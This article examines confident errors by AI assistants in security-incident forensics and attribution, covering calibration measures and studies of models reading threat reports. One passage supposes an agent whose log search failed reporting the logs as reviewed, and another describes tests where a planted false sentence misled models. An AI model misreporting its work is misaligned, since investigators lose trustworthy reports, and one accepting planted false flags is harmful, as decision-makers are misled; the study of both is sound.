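# Confident Error in AI-Assisted Forensics and Attribution During Security Incidents

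## How security incidents are investigated and what counts as a confident error

Incident response is the work of detecting an attack on computer systems, finding out what happened and repairing the damage. It draws on digital forensics, the recovery and interpretation of evidence from machines and networks, and sometimes ends in attribution, the judgment of who is responsible. Investigators increasingly use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for parts of this work. A model can misread a malicious file or name the wrong attacker and still sound certain, and readers may then accept the mistake with the same certainty. A confident error is a wrong finding presented with more certainty than the evidence or the system's track record supports. A finding is a single claim in an investigation, such as "this file steals passwords" or "group X did it".

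In an invented case, two neighbouring states, A and B, are in a crisis over their border. Overnight, software that erases data disables a water utility in state A. The utility's security staff give an AI assistant the evidence they have, and it returns "group X, linked to state B, 90% confident". State A's government wants to know by morning whether state B has attacked it.

In late July 2026, hackers struck water systems in several US states at once, and some utilities issued boil-water notices and switched to manual operation, as Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*. The hackers targeted more than 30 systems in Minnesota alone, according to McLaughlin (2026) in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. The United States was at war with Iran at the time. Public accounts attributed the attacks with different degrees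 of certainty. On August 20, Jones (2026) described them in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* as the suspected work of Iran-linked groups. Two days earlier, Musheno (2026) had titled an analysis *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, without the qualifier "suspected".

### From the alert to the evidence

An investigation usually starts with an alert, which detection software raises when an event on a network, such as a login, a software update or a request to a server, matches a rule for suspicious behaviour. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. Someone in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems, decides whether to close each alert or pass it on for a closer look, which is known as triage. Analysts at large organisations face tens of thousands of alerts a day, and a closed alert may never get a second look (Tsegai,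 Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*). The team declares an incident once the evidence meets set criteria. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the legal definition of an incident, which is broadly an occurrence that endangers information or a system without lawful authority, or that violates security law or policy.

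Language models are used in triage as assistants, which answer questions about material a person gives them, or as agents, which choose their own searches, run tools and decide when they have enough evidence. The security company Intezer says that its agents investigate every alert and pass fewer than 2% to people (Mitchell, 2026, *Intezer launches custom AI agents for security teams*). *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and Wang, 2026) describes work with the security team of a large internet company, whose existing model-based tools processed tens of thousands of raw alerts a day but still left thousands to human analysts. The SherAgent system finishes an investigation in under four minutes, for less than ten cents. Some products also act on what they find. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes an agent that contains "high-confidence"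 threats to Microsoft and Google accounts on its own.

Once the team suspects an attack, it has to save the evidence before repairs destroy it. The contents of a computer's working memory vanish when the power goes off, so NIST's 2006 *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* advises investigators to collect such short-lived data early in many cases. They then copy the disks and compute a digest of the original and of the copy. A digest is a short string of characters that changes if the data change at all, so matching digests show that the copy is faithful. If the evidence may go to court, investigators also keep a chain of custody, a log of everyone who held the evidence and what they did with it.

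At the water utility, the erasing software has ruined much of what was on the disks, so investigators must rely more on data in memory, backups, and logs from routers and central log servers. Meanwhile, engineers who want the pumps running again will press to reinstall everything. Ordinary tools already copy disks and compute digests exactly, so a language model adds little. But an agent can do harm at this stage, because a command it runs on a live machine may overwrite evidence. Its commands belong in the record that Nelson and colleagues ask investigators to keep of their own actions.

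Investigators then try to establish what happened. In NIST's example, one day's firewall log might hold millions of records, of which five relate to the event. Investigators connect relevant records from different sources. A network sensor links an event to a computer, that computer's log links it to a user account, and another log shows what the account did. Specialists analyze malicious files by reading the program's instructions or by running it on an isolated machine and observing what it does. NIST accepts "that no conclusion can yet be drawn" as a proper outcome of this work.

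Investigating a security incident can take months. On December 29, 2025, attackers struck wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, according to The Hacker News (2026). The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, analyses two data-erasing programs and how the attackers distributed them, with separate sections on attribution, technical traces and methods. It was published about a month after the attack and was still incomplete. CERT Polska later investigated a second affected heat and power plant for more than three months and discovered a route of attack that nobody had observed before.

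Researchers building investigation agents have focused mostly on this reconstruction. In the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), 22% of papers cover log and traffic analysis, 13% incident investigation, 5% attack attribution, and 3% forensic analysis.

### Indicators, methods and threat reports

To connect an attack with earlier ones, investigators use threat reports, which are accounts of attacks and attackers that companies and governments publish. The simplest comparison uses indicators, which are technical traces of an attack such as a file's fingerprint (its digest), a domain or a network address. Software matches indicators exactly, but attackers can replace them quickly, and the security company SentinelOne finds in *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph* that indicators are becoming less useful on their own.

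An attacker's habits are harder to change. Investigators call them TTPs, for tactics, techniques and procedures, from most general to most specific. Stealing passwords is a tactic, copying them from a computer's memory is a technique, and doing so with a particular tool and set of commands is a procedure. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue, gives techniques standard numbers so that analysts can compare attacks.

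But many attackers share the same techniques. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious use of its Claude models to 482 techniques in the catalogue. Almost 65% of the accounts had used a model to disguise files or code. Disguised code at the water utility would therefore barely narrow the field of suspects, though an unusual procedure would narrow it more.

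Models now also read threat reports. SentinelOne's system extracts indicators, techniques and the attacker's name, aliases and country of origin, and turns them into structured records. Its instructions grade evidence as high, medium or low, tell the model to ignore low-grade evidence, and require the answer "None" where a report offers no adequate evidence. One line of the prompt reads, "Absence of evidence for one label is not evidence for another." The company needed these rules because much of the context in a threat report is implied, and a model has to infer it. *CyberThreat-Eval*, by Chen, Feng and colleagues, tested models on the daily work of threat researchers, from sorting sources to drafting the report, and found that the models struggled to tell correct information from incorrect. A mistake in a published report can therefore enter a new investigation as if it were evidence.

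### Group, organisation, state

Attribution can stop at any of three levels: the threat group, the organisation whose people did the work (perhaps a unit of an intelligence service or a criminal gang), or the state that directed or backed that organisation. A threat group is a set of intrusions that analysts judge to be the work of one actor. People in the field often call it an APT, short for "advanced persistent threat", when the actor seems to work for a state. A group can have a label long before anyone knows who its members are. According to its *Threat Attribution Framework*, the security company TrendAI tracks clusters of similar activity from early on, tests its conclusions against rival explanations, and assigns a final name only when the data support one.

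Analysts can agree on which state was behind an attack but disagree on the group and the organisation, as they did over the December attacks. CERT Polska attributed these to Static Tundra, a group that analysts link to Center 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). The Hacker News noted that the security companies ESET and Dragos had named Sandworm, with moderate confidence. Sandworm is a different group, which the US and British governments have tied to Russian military intelligence.

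How far an investigator has to take attribution depends on what the answer is for. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes the machine the attack came from, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible. An engineer who wants to block the traffic needs to identify only the machine. A government considering retaliation needs to identify the responsible party, which Lin writes involves legal and political questions as well as factual ones. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe a similar progression from how an intrusion worked, to what kind of operation it was, to who was behind it and why. They expect uncertainty to grow along the way, because technical traces can establish how someone broke in but not, by themselves, the motive.

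The assistant's answer about the water utility does not separate these levels. "Group X, linked to state B, 90% confident" contains at least two findings, that X did it and that X works for B, but only one number. Suppose the 90% applies to the first finding, and there is an 80% chance that X acted for B if X did it. The chance that B attacked through X is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. B might also have used another group, which would raise the total probability for B, and in the Polish case the state was less disputed than the group. A reader cannot tell which of these calculations, if any, the assistant made. The reader also cannot tell from "linked to" whether B commands the group or merely tolerates it.

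The last step is the report to decision-makers. NIST tells analysts to give every plausible explanation due consideration when the evidence is incomplete, but this conflicts with its observation that senior managers may want only an overview. Rid and Buchanan also hold that detail must decrease as a report moves up the hierarchy, or it will overwhelm readers. These cuts can easily remove the rival explanation or the reason for doubt. Intezer's customers can build AI agents that write reports and handover notes, so one system may now investigate an incident, rate its own certainty and write the summary.

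### When an error is a confident one

The assistant's answer is a confident error if three conditions hold. First, the finding is wrong because group X was not responsible. Second, the evidence, the assistant's record on comparable questions, or both fall short of justifying 90% confidence. Third, someone may act on the answer, such as a minister weighing a response or an engineer blocking an address. Closing an alert also counts as acting, and with a product like Blackpoint's, the high rating itself triggers the action. A wrong guess in a classroom exercise can meet the first two conditions but not the third, because nobody will act on it.

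When a decision has to be made, usually nobody can check whether the finding is true. It is easier to check whether the finding claims more than the evidence supports, because a reviewer can judge that without knowing who is guilty.

The word "hallucination" is often used for any false output from a model, but it is more useful for content that has no support in the sources, such as a threat report that does not exist or an address that appears in no log. A confident error can occur without hallucination. Tsegai and colleagues gave five agent designs 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario, 225 of them caused by the attack. When the agents' searches for surrounding activity returned no records, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the alerts that came from the attack. The empty results were real, but the agents treated them as a sign that nothing was wrong, when the searches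 might have covered the wrong machine or the wrong hour.

Bad reasoning of this sort often gives the right answer, which is why findings are judged one at a time. The other 1,022 alerts in the test were harmless, so an agent that closed every alert unread would have been right 82% of the time while missing every attack. Suppose that group X did attack the water utility, but the assistant named X because it invented a match between the erasing software and X's older tools. The attribution to X is true, so it is not a confident error, but the claimed match is a separate finding that is false and stated as fact. It becomes a confident error once someone may rely on it, for instance in the next investigation.

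An honest error is a wrong finding that came with the right amount of doubt. An attribution such as "Possibly group X, 30%" can be wrong without misleading anyone. A wrong answer given at 90% confidence can also be an honest error if the evidence in hand supported that figure and the system's 90% answers are right nine times in ten, since one in ten will still be wrong. A single miss therefore does not show overconfidence. Detecting overconfidence requires measuring calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often claims made at that confidence are true, over many answers. Those answers have to come from similar work, because a good record on common criminal malware is weak evidence of reliability on sabotage in a border crisis.

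A model's false statement is deceptive only if the model presents as true something its own processing treats as false, in order to mislead. Suppose an agent's search of the utility's backup logs times out, and its report reads "backup logs reviewed, no other intruder found". The agent may have registered the failure and hidden it to complete the task, or the failure may have been lost from the material it was summarising. The report would read the same either way. An analyst can show that the claim is false by comparing the report with the log of the agent's commands, but needs evidence about the model's reasoning to call it a lie. Attackers can also cause a confident error in a model that has no tendency to deceive, by planting evidence that incriminates someone else (a false flag).

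## Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

The assistant at the water utility attached "90%" to its attribution. That figure is only as useful as the system's calibration. Tests on threat reports have found large gaps between confidence and accuracy in models from both 2024 and 2026, although the best recent models are much better calibrated on short general questions.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

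Researchers measure a model's confidence in several ways, which can give different numbers for the same answer.

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each calculated from the text before it. If the name of group X takes three tokens with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98, the name's probability is 0.84. Long answers get low products because they are long, so some researchers use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.94 for the same name. Both numbers measure how likely the model was to write those words, not how likely the claim is to be true. If group X goes by two names, the model may split its probability between them even though both names identify the same group.

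Stated confidence is the certainty that a model reports in words or as a number, such as the assistant's "90% confident". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users see only the finished text, not the probabilities behind it, so stated confidence is what people read. But the model generates this figure as text, and according to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), models learn how people express confidence, not how often people are right when they do. The figure also changes with the wording of the request. Even so, in models trained to follow instructions, stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than token probability.

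Self-consistency is the share of repeated runs in which a model gives the same answer. To measure it, an analyst asks the same question several times, with some randomness in token choice, and counts the answers. If the assistant names group X in six runs out of ten, its self-consistency is 0.6, whatever confidence it states. Measuring self-consistency takes more computing than asking once and shows only how stable the answer is, so a model that misreads a log the same way every time scores 1.0.

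Readers also judge a model's confidence from its behaviour, such as hedging or declining to answer. These signals all differ from analytic confidence, the rating an intelligence agency gives to the evidence behind a judgment.

Confidence figures can be poorly calibrated and still rank answers well, meaning that the numbers are far from the actual accuracy but answers with higher confidence are right more often. A system that assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time, and 85% to answers that are right 30% of the time, has good ranking and poor calibration. Consistency, meaning the same answer each time from the same evidence, doesn't guarantee good calibration or good ranking.

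### Measuring calibration

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, a researcher sorts findings into bins of similar confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of findings that were right, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the number of findings, nₖ the number in bin k, aₖ the share of those that were right, and cₖ their average confidence. Perfect calibration gives 0.

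The Brier score needs no bins. Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts, and forecasting contests still use it. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p in a finding and the outcome y, which is 1 if the finding was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Suppose the utility's staff later check twenty of the assistant's findings. The assistant gave ten of them a confidence of 0.9, and six of those were right. It gave the other ten 0.6, and five were right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0.1, and each bin holds half the findings, so the ECE is 0.20. For the Brier score, a right finding at 0.9 adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81, while a right finding at 0.6 adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The sum is 0.06 + 3.24 + 0.80 + 1.80 = 5.90, and dividing by twenty gives 0.295. Lower scores are better, and stating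 50% for every finding would have scored 0.25, so the staff would have been better off without the assistant's confidence figures.

The confidence figures are also only slightly better than chance at ranking right findings above wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong finding, the right one has the higher figure 55% of the time, counting ties as half. Researchers call this share the AUROC.

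ECE has well-known weaknesses. It depends on how the researcher draws the bins, and it does not show whether the errors come from too much confidence or too little. Uninformative confidence figures can also produce a good ECE. Eleven of the twenty findings were right, so an assistant that attached 0.55 to every one of them would have an ECE of zero, yet nobody could tell from those figures which findings to check. The Brier score is less vulnerable to this problem, because a system gets its best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. But the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it does not measure calibration alone.

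Good calibration does not stop a model from stating falsehoods. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can earn a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it writes.

### A test on 350 threat reports

Earlier studies found that models extract facts from threat reports with a precision of 83% to 89%. Precision is the share of a model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the model finds. Those studies tested models on sentences and paragraphs of about 20 to 100 words, while *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) used 350 whole reports averaging 3,009 words. The reports describe campaigns by 86 threat groups between 2008 and 2020. The paper tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro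 and Mistral Large 2, all from 2024.

The models had two tasks. In the extraction task, a model received a report and had to return the threat group, the campaign (the group plus a starting date), the vulnerabilities the attackers exploited, and the attack vector (how they got in, such as through a phishing link). In the memory task, a model received a group's name and description and had to supply the group's country, goals, and type (such as criminal or state-backed), along with the vulnerabilities and attack vectors it had used. The researchers ran each task with instructions alone, with a few solved examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). They used 70% of the data for examples and training and tested on the rest.

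The confidence score for each field of the answer is the product of that field's token probabilities. Only GPT-4o has these scores, because the other two models did not expose token probabilities. The table gives GPT-4o's precision and recall with instructions alone, and its expected calibration error (ECE) under all three conditions.

| GPT-4o's answer | Precision | Recall | ECE, instructions only | ECE, with examples | ECE, fine-tuned |
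|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: threat group | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Extraction: campaign | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Extraction: vulnerabilities | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Extraction: attack vector | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Memory: goals | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Memory: type of group | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Memory: country | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
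| Memory: vulnerabilities | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Memory: attack vectors | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All three models did best at extracting the threat group, which they got right 87% to 89% of the time. They found about nine in ten of the exploited vulnerabilities, but around three in ten of those they listed were wrong. They did much worse from memory. Even the best model, Mistral Large 2, gave the wrong country for 22% of the groups, and no model recalled more than 17% of the vulnerabilities. So when an assistant extracts "group X" from a report and adds "linked to state B" from memory, the group name is fairly reliable but the link to a state is less so.

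Giving the models solved examples did not help consistently. The examples raised GPT-4o's precision in extracting vulnerabilities from 0.67 to 0.74 but lowered its accuracy on countries from 70% to 56%. The largest gain was in identifying the type of group, where Gemini went from 2% to 54%. Gemini had probably misunderstood at first which labels to use, since a handful of examples about other groups could hardly have supplied missing knowledge. Mezzi and colleagues instead read the 2% as an almost complete lack of knowledge.

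Fine-tuning often worsened accuracy or calibration. GPT-4o's accuracy on threat groups fell from 87% to 68%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) for campaigns nearly doubled. After fine-tuning, it recalled no vulnerabilities correctly from memory, and its ECE on that task rose to 0.91. ECE alone does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but when every answer is wrong, an ECE that high can only reflect overconfidence. However, calibration on extracted vulnerabilities improved, and Gemini became much better at extracting attack vectors.

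Some of these figures should be treated with caution. With 30% of 86 groups held back, the fine-tuned models were tested on only about 26 groups in the memory task, so a single group moves a score by about four points. The published scores of the fine-tuned GPT-4o and the fine-tuned Mistral also agree to two decimals on every item in both tasks, which is very unlikely for two separately trained models and may be a copying error. The calibration scores for extracted attack vectors include an ECE of 0.13 but a Brier score of 0.46. Giving every answer 50% confidence would produce a Brier score of 0.25, so a score of 0.46 requires gaps between confidence and accuracy much larger than 0.13. The two scores are therefore hard to reconcile if both come from the same right-or-wrong judgments.

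Mezzi and colleagues measured consistency by giving each model the same input ten times, with the settings that minimise randomness, and calculating an interval for the average score. In extraction, no interval was wider than 0.02. In the memory task, the widest was 0.06, for Gemini's recall of vulnerabilities (0.19 to 0.25). The variation in extraction was therefore small, although they call the models inconsistent. The intervals understate the changes a user might notice, because they describe an average over many reports, and a new mistake in one report can cancel a correction in another. Still, most of the errors probably recurred from run to run, so asking again would not have exposed them.

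### Newer models on the same reports

Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, tested three newer models on the same collection in October 2026, the low-cost DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash and the more capable GPT-6.1-Sol. Qian asked each model to extract threat groups, vulnerabilities and attack techniques from 315 reports and to state a confidence from 0 to 100 for each item. Qian also ran every extraction five more times to measure self-consistency.

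The models found most of the items in the answer key, with recall between 0.81 and 0.99, but precision was only 0.03 to 0.34. GLM-5.3-Flash listed about 15 vulnerabilities per report in the held-out portion, where the answer key had at most two. Average stated confidence was above 80%, but only 5% to 32% of the listed items were right, which gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.53 to 0.94. GPT-6.1-Sol's ECE was no better, at 0.63 to 0.94.

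Almost none of the wrong items were invented. An automated search found a source in the report for at least 99.7% of the wrongly listed vulnerabilities. Qian then estimated the makeup of the whole output from a labelled sample of 360 items. Unsupported items made up 1.2%, while 65.6% were background mentions, meaning items that appear in the report but do not belong to the attack in question. Another 19.9% did belong to the attack but were missing from the answer key, which lists only the main items of each campaign. Qian describes these as shares of the false positives, but the categories add up to 100% only if they include the 12.7% of items that matched the key. Among the false positives alone, background mentions would be about three-quarters.

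Threat reports often contain background mentions because they compare attacks. A report on group X might note that another group once used the same erasing software, or list older flaws in the same product. A model that returns all of these has copied them correctly, but they don't answer the question it was asked. Mezzi and colleagues had suspected this cause, and it recurred in 30 newer reports from 2022 to 2025, where background mentions were again the largest category of error. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) similarly traces most failures to evidence that is scattered, entangled and quick to change, rather than to hallucination. For a reader at the water utility, a background mention is harder to catch than an invention, because searching the report for the name will find it.

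Self-consistency was a better guide to accuracy than stated confidence. On the larger portion of the reports, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.33, against 0.53 to 0.94 for stated confidence. It also ranked answers better in most cases, which makes it more useful for deciding what people should review first. When Qian took the 30% of threat groups that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had named most consistently, half were right, compared with 32% overall. The model's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and more than 97% of all stated figures lay between 80 and 100. GLM-5.3-Flash was an exception, because its stated confidence ranked threat groups well.

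### Why the two studies' figures differ

Mezzi and colleagues report a precision of about 0.7 for extracted vulnerabilities, and Qian reports less than 0.1. The two studies scored answers differently, so the gap does not show that models got worse. Qian counted every item a model listed as an answer and compared the list with a key of main items only. According to Qian, Mezzi and colleagues matched only the main items. The studies also define attack vectors differently, and Qian warns against putting the two sets of figures in one table. Their calibration figures are not comparable either, because one study used GPT-4o's token probabilities and the other mostly used the confidence that models stated.

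Strict scoring also inflates the calibration error. Suppose a model lists ten vulnerabilities at 90% confidence each. Two are on the answer key, three more belong to the attack but are missing from the key, and five are background. Under strict scoring, only two are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 70 points. Counting all five relevant ones reduces it to 40. When Qian rescored the sample by relevance, the calibration error of self-consistency shrank in five of six groups of results, in one case from 0.62 to 0.38. But strict scoring can't fully explain the overconfidence in stated figures. Counting the 19.9% of items that were relevant as correct, along with the 10% that were right by any standard, brings accuracy to about 30%, still at least 50 points below the average stated confidence.

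The labels came from language models. Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3, from companies whose models were not in the test, judged whether each item belonged to the attack, and a third model settled the hard disagreements. Agreement between the first two, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.79 without the borderline cases and 0.68 with them. No person had checked the labels, and a model can make the same mistake it is judging. When Qian asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to review its own output, it accepted as relevant 92.5% of the false positives that appeared in the text, almost the same share as for correct items. If the labelling models shared this weakness, the true number of background mentions would be higher than the estimate. The finding that models rarely invent vulnerabilities is more reliable because it comes from a search of the text.

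### What one added sentence does

Qian also tested whether confidence would fall when a report contained a false claim. In each of 45 cases, Qian inserted one sentence, written in the style of the report, that linked the attack to an unrelated vulnerability. DeepSeek-V4-Flash listed the false vulnerability as part of the attack in 95.6% of cases, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so in all of them. A sentence that blamed the wrong organisation misled the models in 73.3% and 95.6% of cases, respectively. Both models stated about as much confidence in the false items as in the true ones, and repeated the false items just as consistently across runs.

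This test is demanding because the model had only the report to go on, and a person in the same position might well believe the added sentence too. Accepting a plain assertion is also close to the assigned task of extracting what the report contains. Errors are a fairer sign of poor reading when the added sentence mentioned a false vulnerability but explicitly called it unrelated. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still tied the vulnerability to the attack in 26.7% of these cases, with an average stated confidence of 98%, while GLM-5.3-Flash did so in only 4.5%. Qian did not run the test on GPT-6.1-Sol, a stronger model that might handle such sentences better.

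Models readily accept plain assertions, so a high confidence figure may mean only that the text they read supports the answer clearly and repeatedly, even if the text is wrong. If one vendor's blog post wrongly attributes wiper malware to group X, an assistant that reads the post may report that attribution with 95% confidence in every run. A sentence planted as a false flag could have the same effect.

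### The daily work of threat researchers

CyberThreat-Eval, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, covers the daily work of threat researchers, which involves more than extraction. Its tasks come from analysts at Microsoft, whose decisions serve as the answer key. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all much less capable than the models of late 2026.

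When choosing which incoming articles deserved attention, the models missed at most 9% of the relevant ones, but only 27% to 40% of those they accepted were relevant. Qian's result was similar. At the drafting stage, accuracy was lower when the task required more interpretation. Between 69% and 88% of the extracted indicators were correct. In one error, a model mistook the identifier of a software revision for the fingerprint of a malicious file. For TTPs, which a model often has to infer from a description of behaviour, precision was 18% to 35% and recall 14% to 23%.

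The models were also better at explaining how an attack worked than at describing who was behind it. On a five-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4o scored 3.5 for explaining causes and 1.5 for profiling attackers. GPT-4o also did the grading, using instructions that were revised until its verdicts agreed with those of experts in more than 95% of a trial set of about 100 articles.

In the benchmark's attacker profiles, every model scored higher for clarity than for accuracy. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, for instance, scored 3.7 for clarity and 2.4 for accuracy. The benchmark does not measure confidence, but clear prose can make a weak finding look well founded even when it gives no percentage for confidence.

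Microsoft's analysts use a system that adds web searches, checks against outside databases such as VirusTotal, and corrections from experts. It improved precision by 2 to 5 percentage points for indicators and by 1 to 7 for tactics, techniques, and procedures (TTPs), but slightly lowered recall for TTPs. The paper's text reports a 26-point gain for indicators, but its detailed results do not support that figure. The quality of the attacker profiles improved much more. In one case, the system reported that many devices of a certain make shipped with a blank administrator password, a detail an expert had missed after reading several articles.

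### Newer models on general questions

Ordinary training can make models sound sure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before companies train them to follow instructions and please users, and that this later training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help the score. A model trained for conversation is also more confident in an answer when it appears as the model's own than when it comes from a user. This is a problem for an assistant that must review its earlier findings as new evidence arrives.

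Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study by Trent Cash and colleagues that compared people with four older chatbots on trivia, predictions and a drawing game. The people and the chatbots were all overconfident beforehand, but only the people lowered their estimates afterwards. A version of Gemini predicted that it would recognise about ten of twenty sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had recognised more than fourteen.

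Recent results are better but uneven. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for every answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. A model that guessed at random and stated 25% each time would get a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% every time, it would have scored 0.143, so its stated probabilities did help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

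However, five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it. Within a generation, larger models did better than smaller ones, and GPT-5 scored worst at its lowest reasoning setting. This matters for security work because companies that process thousands of alerts a day have reason to choose small, cheap models.

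Models also differ in how often they decline to answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. On an earlier version of the ranking, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43. The net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so the model answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined only about 9%. It therefore gave a wrong answer to nearly three in four of the questions it did not answer correctly, and declined the rest.

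Other models decline to answer far more readily. Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of admitting that it does not know. Two versions of Gemini 4 now have the lowest rate, at 4%. The lowest rate listed in spring 2026 was 17%, though the test has changed since then. A model can achieve a low rate by declining nearly every question, so a low rate does not prove that it knows the answers. On one of the 2026 rankings, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%.

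Good results on such tests do not necessarily carry over to investigations. The test questions are short and have one settled answer, which a model either can or cannot recall. A threat report contains the right name along with several other real names, and a model can have high confidence that it read a name correctly but still be wrong about that name's role. Qian's results for GPT-6.1-Sol, a model newer than any in ConfidenceBench, suggest that progress on general questions has not solved this problem, even allowing for the strict scoring.

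Buyers of these systems can rarely look up a model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration, although OpenAI had reported it for GPT-4. Some outside organisations publish calibration results. Scale AI lists a calibration error, calculated from stated confidence, for models tested on the difficult Humanity's Last Exam, but ranks the models by accuracy.

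## Errors in malware analysis and in reconstructing an intrusion

An investigator can make three kinds of claim about a suspicious file: that it contains certain code, that the code could do something harmful, and that the code did so on the network under investigation. Each claim needs different evidence. If an assistant finds password-stealing code in a file and reports that the attackers stole a water utility's passwords, it is claiming a theft without having looked at any record of what the code did on the utility's network.

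### Contents, capability and events

Suppose a file from the utility includes a Windows function for opening network connections. Ordinary software can confirm this. But the function may belong to a standard library that the program never uses, or it may only fetch updates. To show that the program could send passwords to the attackers, an analyst has to trace the code from the part that collects passwords to the part that opens the connection. Even then, the program may never have sent anything, perhaps because the firewall blocked it or the attackers' server was offline. Only network records can show whether it did, and a log of an encrypted connection still doesn't show what was sent.

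Static analysis examines a file without running it. Tools list the outside functions a program calls, the text inside it and any digital signature. This is good evidence of what a file contains, but many attackers pack their programs, compressing or encrypting them so that the real instructions appear only when the program runs.

Decompilation is a kind of static analysis that turns machine instructions back into something like the original source code. It is the main way to find out what a program could do. The result is hard to read because malware authors usually remove function names and the tools that build a program add a lot of their own code. When Xuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built programs from leaked malware source code in *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent*, one project with 121 functions in its source became a program with 4,474.

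Dynamic analysis, which means running the program on an isolated machine (a sandbox), shows only what the program did during that run. Xuan and colleagues describe a malicious Windows program that disables security software only when it runs inside a protected browser, so a sandbox without that browser would record nothing unusual. A program that does nothing unusual in a sandbox may therefore still be harmful, and one that does cause harm there may not have done the same thing at the utility.

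### Verdicts from a file's contents

Choi (2026), in *MARS*, tested how well models judge files from static evidence. The test set had 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, about half of them malicious. Six models received the same evidence on each file, including imported functions, text and signatures, but no decompiled code. Each model judged every file in two ways. For a direct verdict, it answered "benign", "suspicious", "malicious" or "unknown". For an itemised verdict, it listed separate claims about the file and gave each one a category and a severity from 1 to 5. A fixed formula outside the model then added up the claims:

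score = Σ (category weight × severity multiplier)

Suppose a model lists a suspicious system function (weight 2.2) at severity 4 (multiplier 1.25), a web address (weight 1.0) at severity 3 (multiplier 1.0) and a trusted signature (weight −1.5) at severity 3. The file's score is 2.75 + 1.0 − 1.5 = 2.25. Choi used 197 other files to set a cut-off for each model. This file would be benign under DeepSeek-V4-Pro's cut-off of 2.575 and suspicious under Gemma4-31B's cut-off of 2.1. A file counts as malicious at twice the cut-off.

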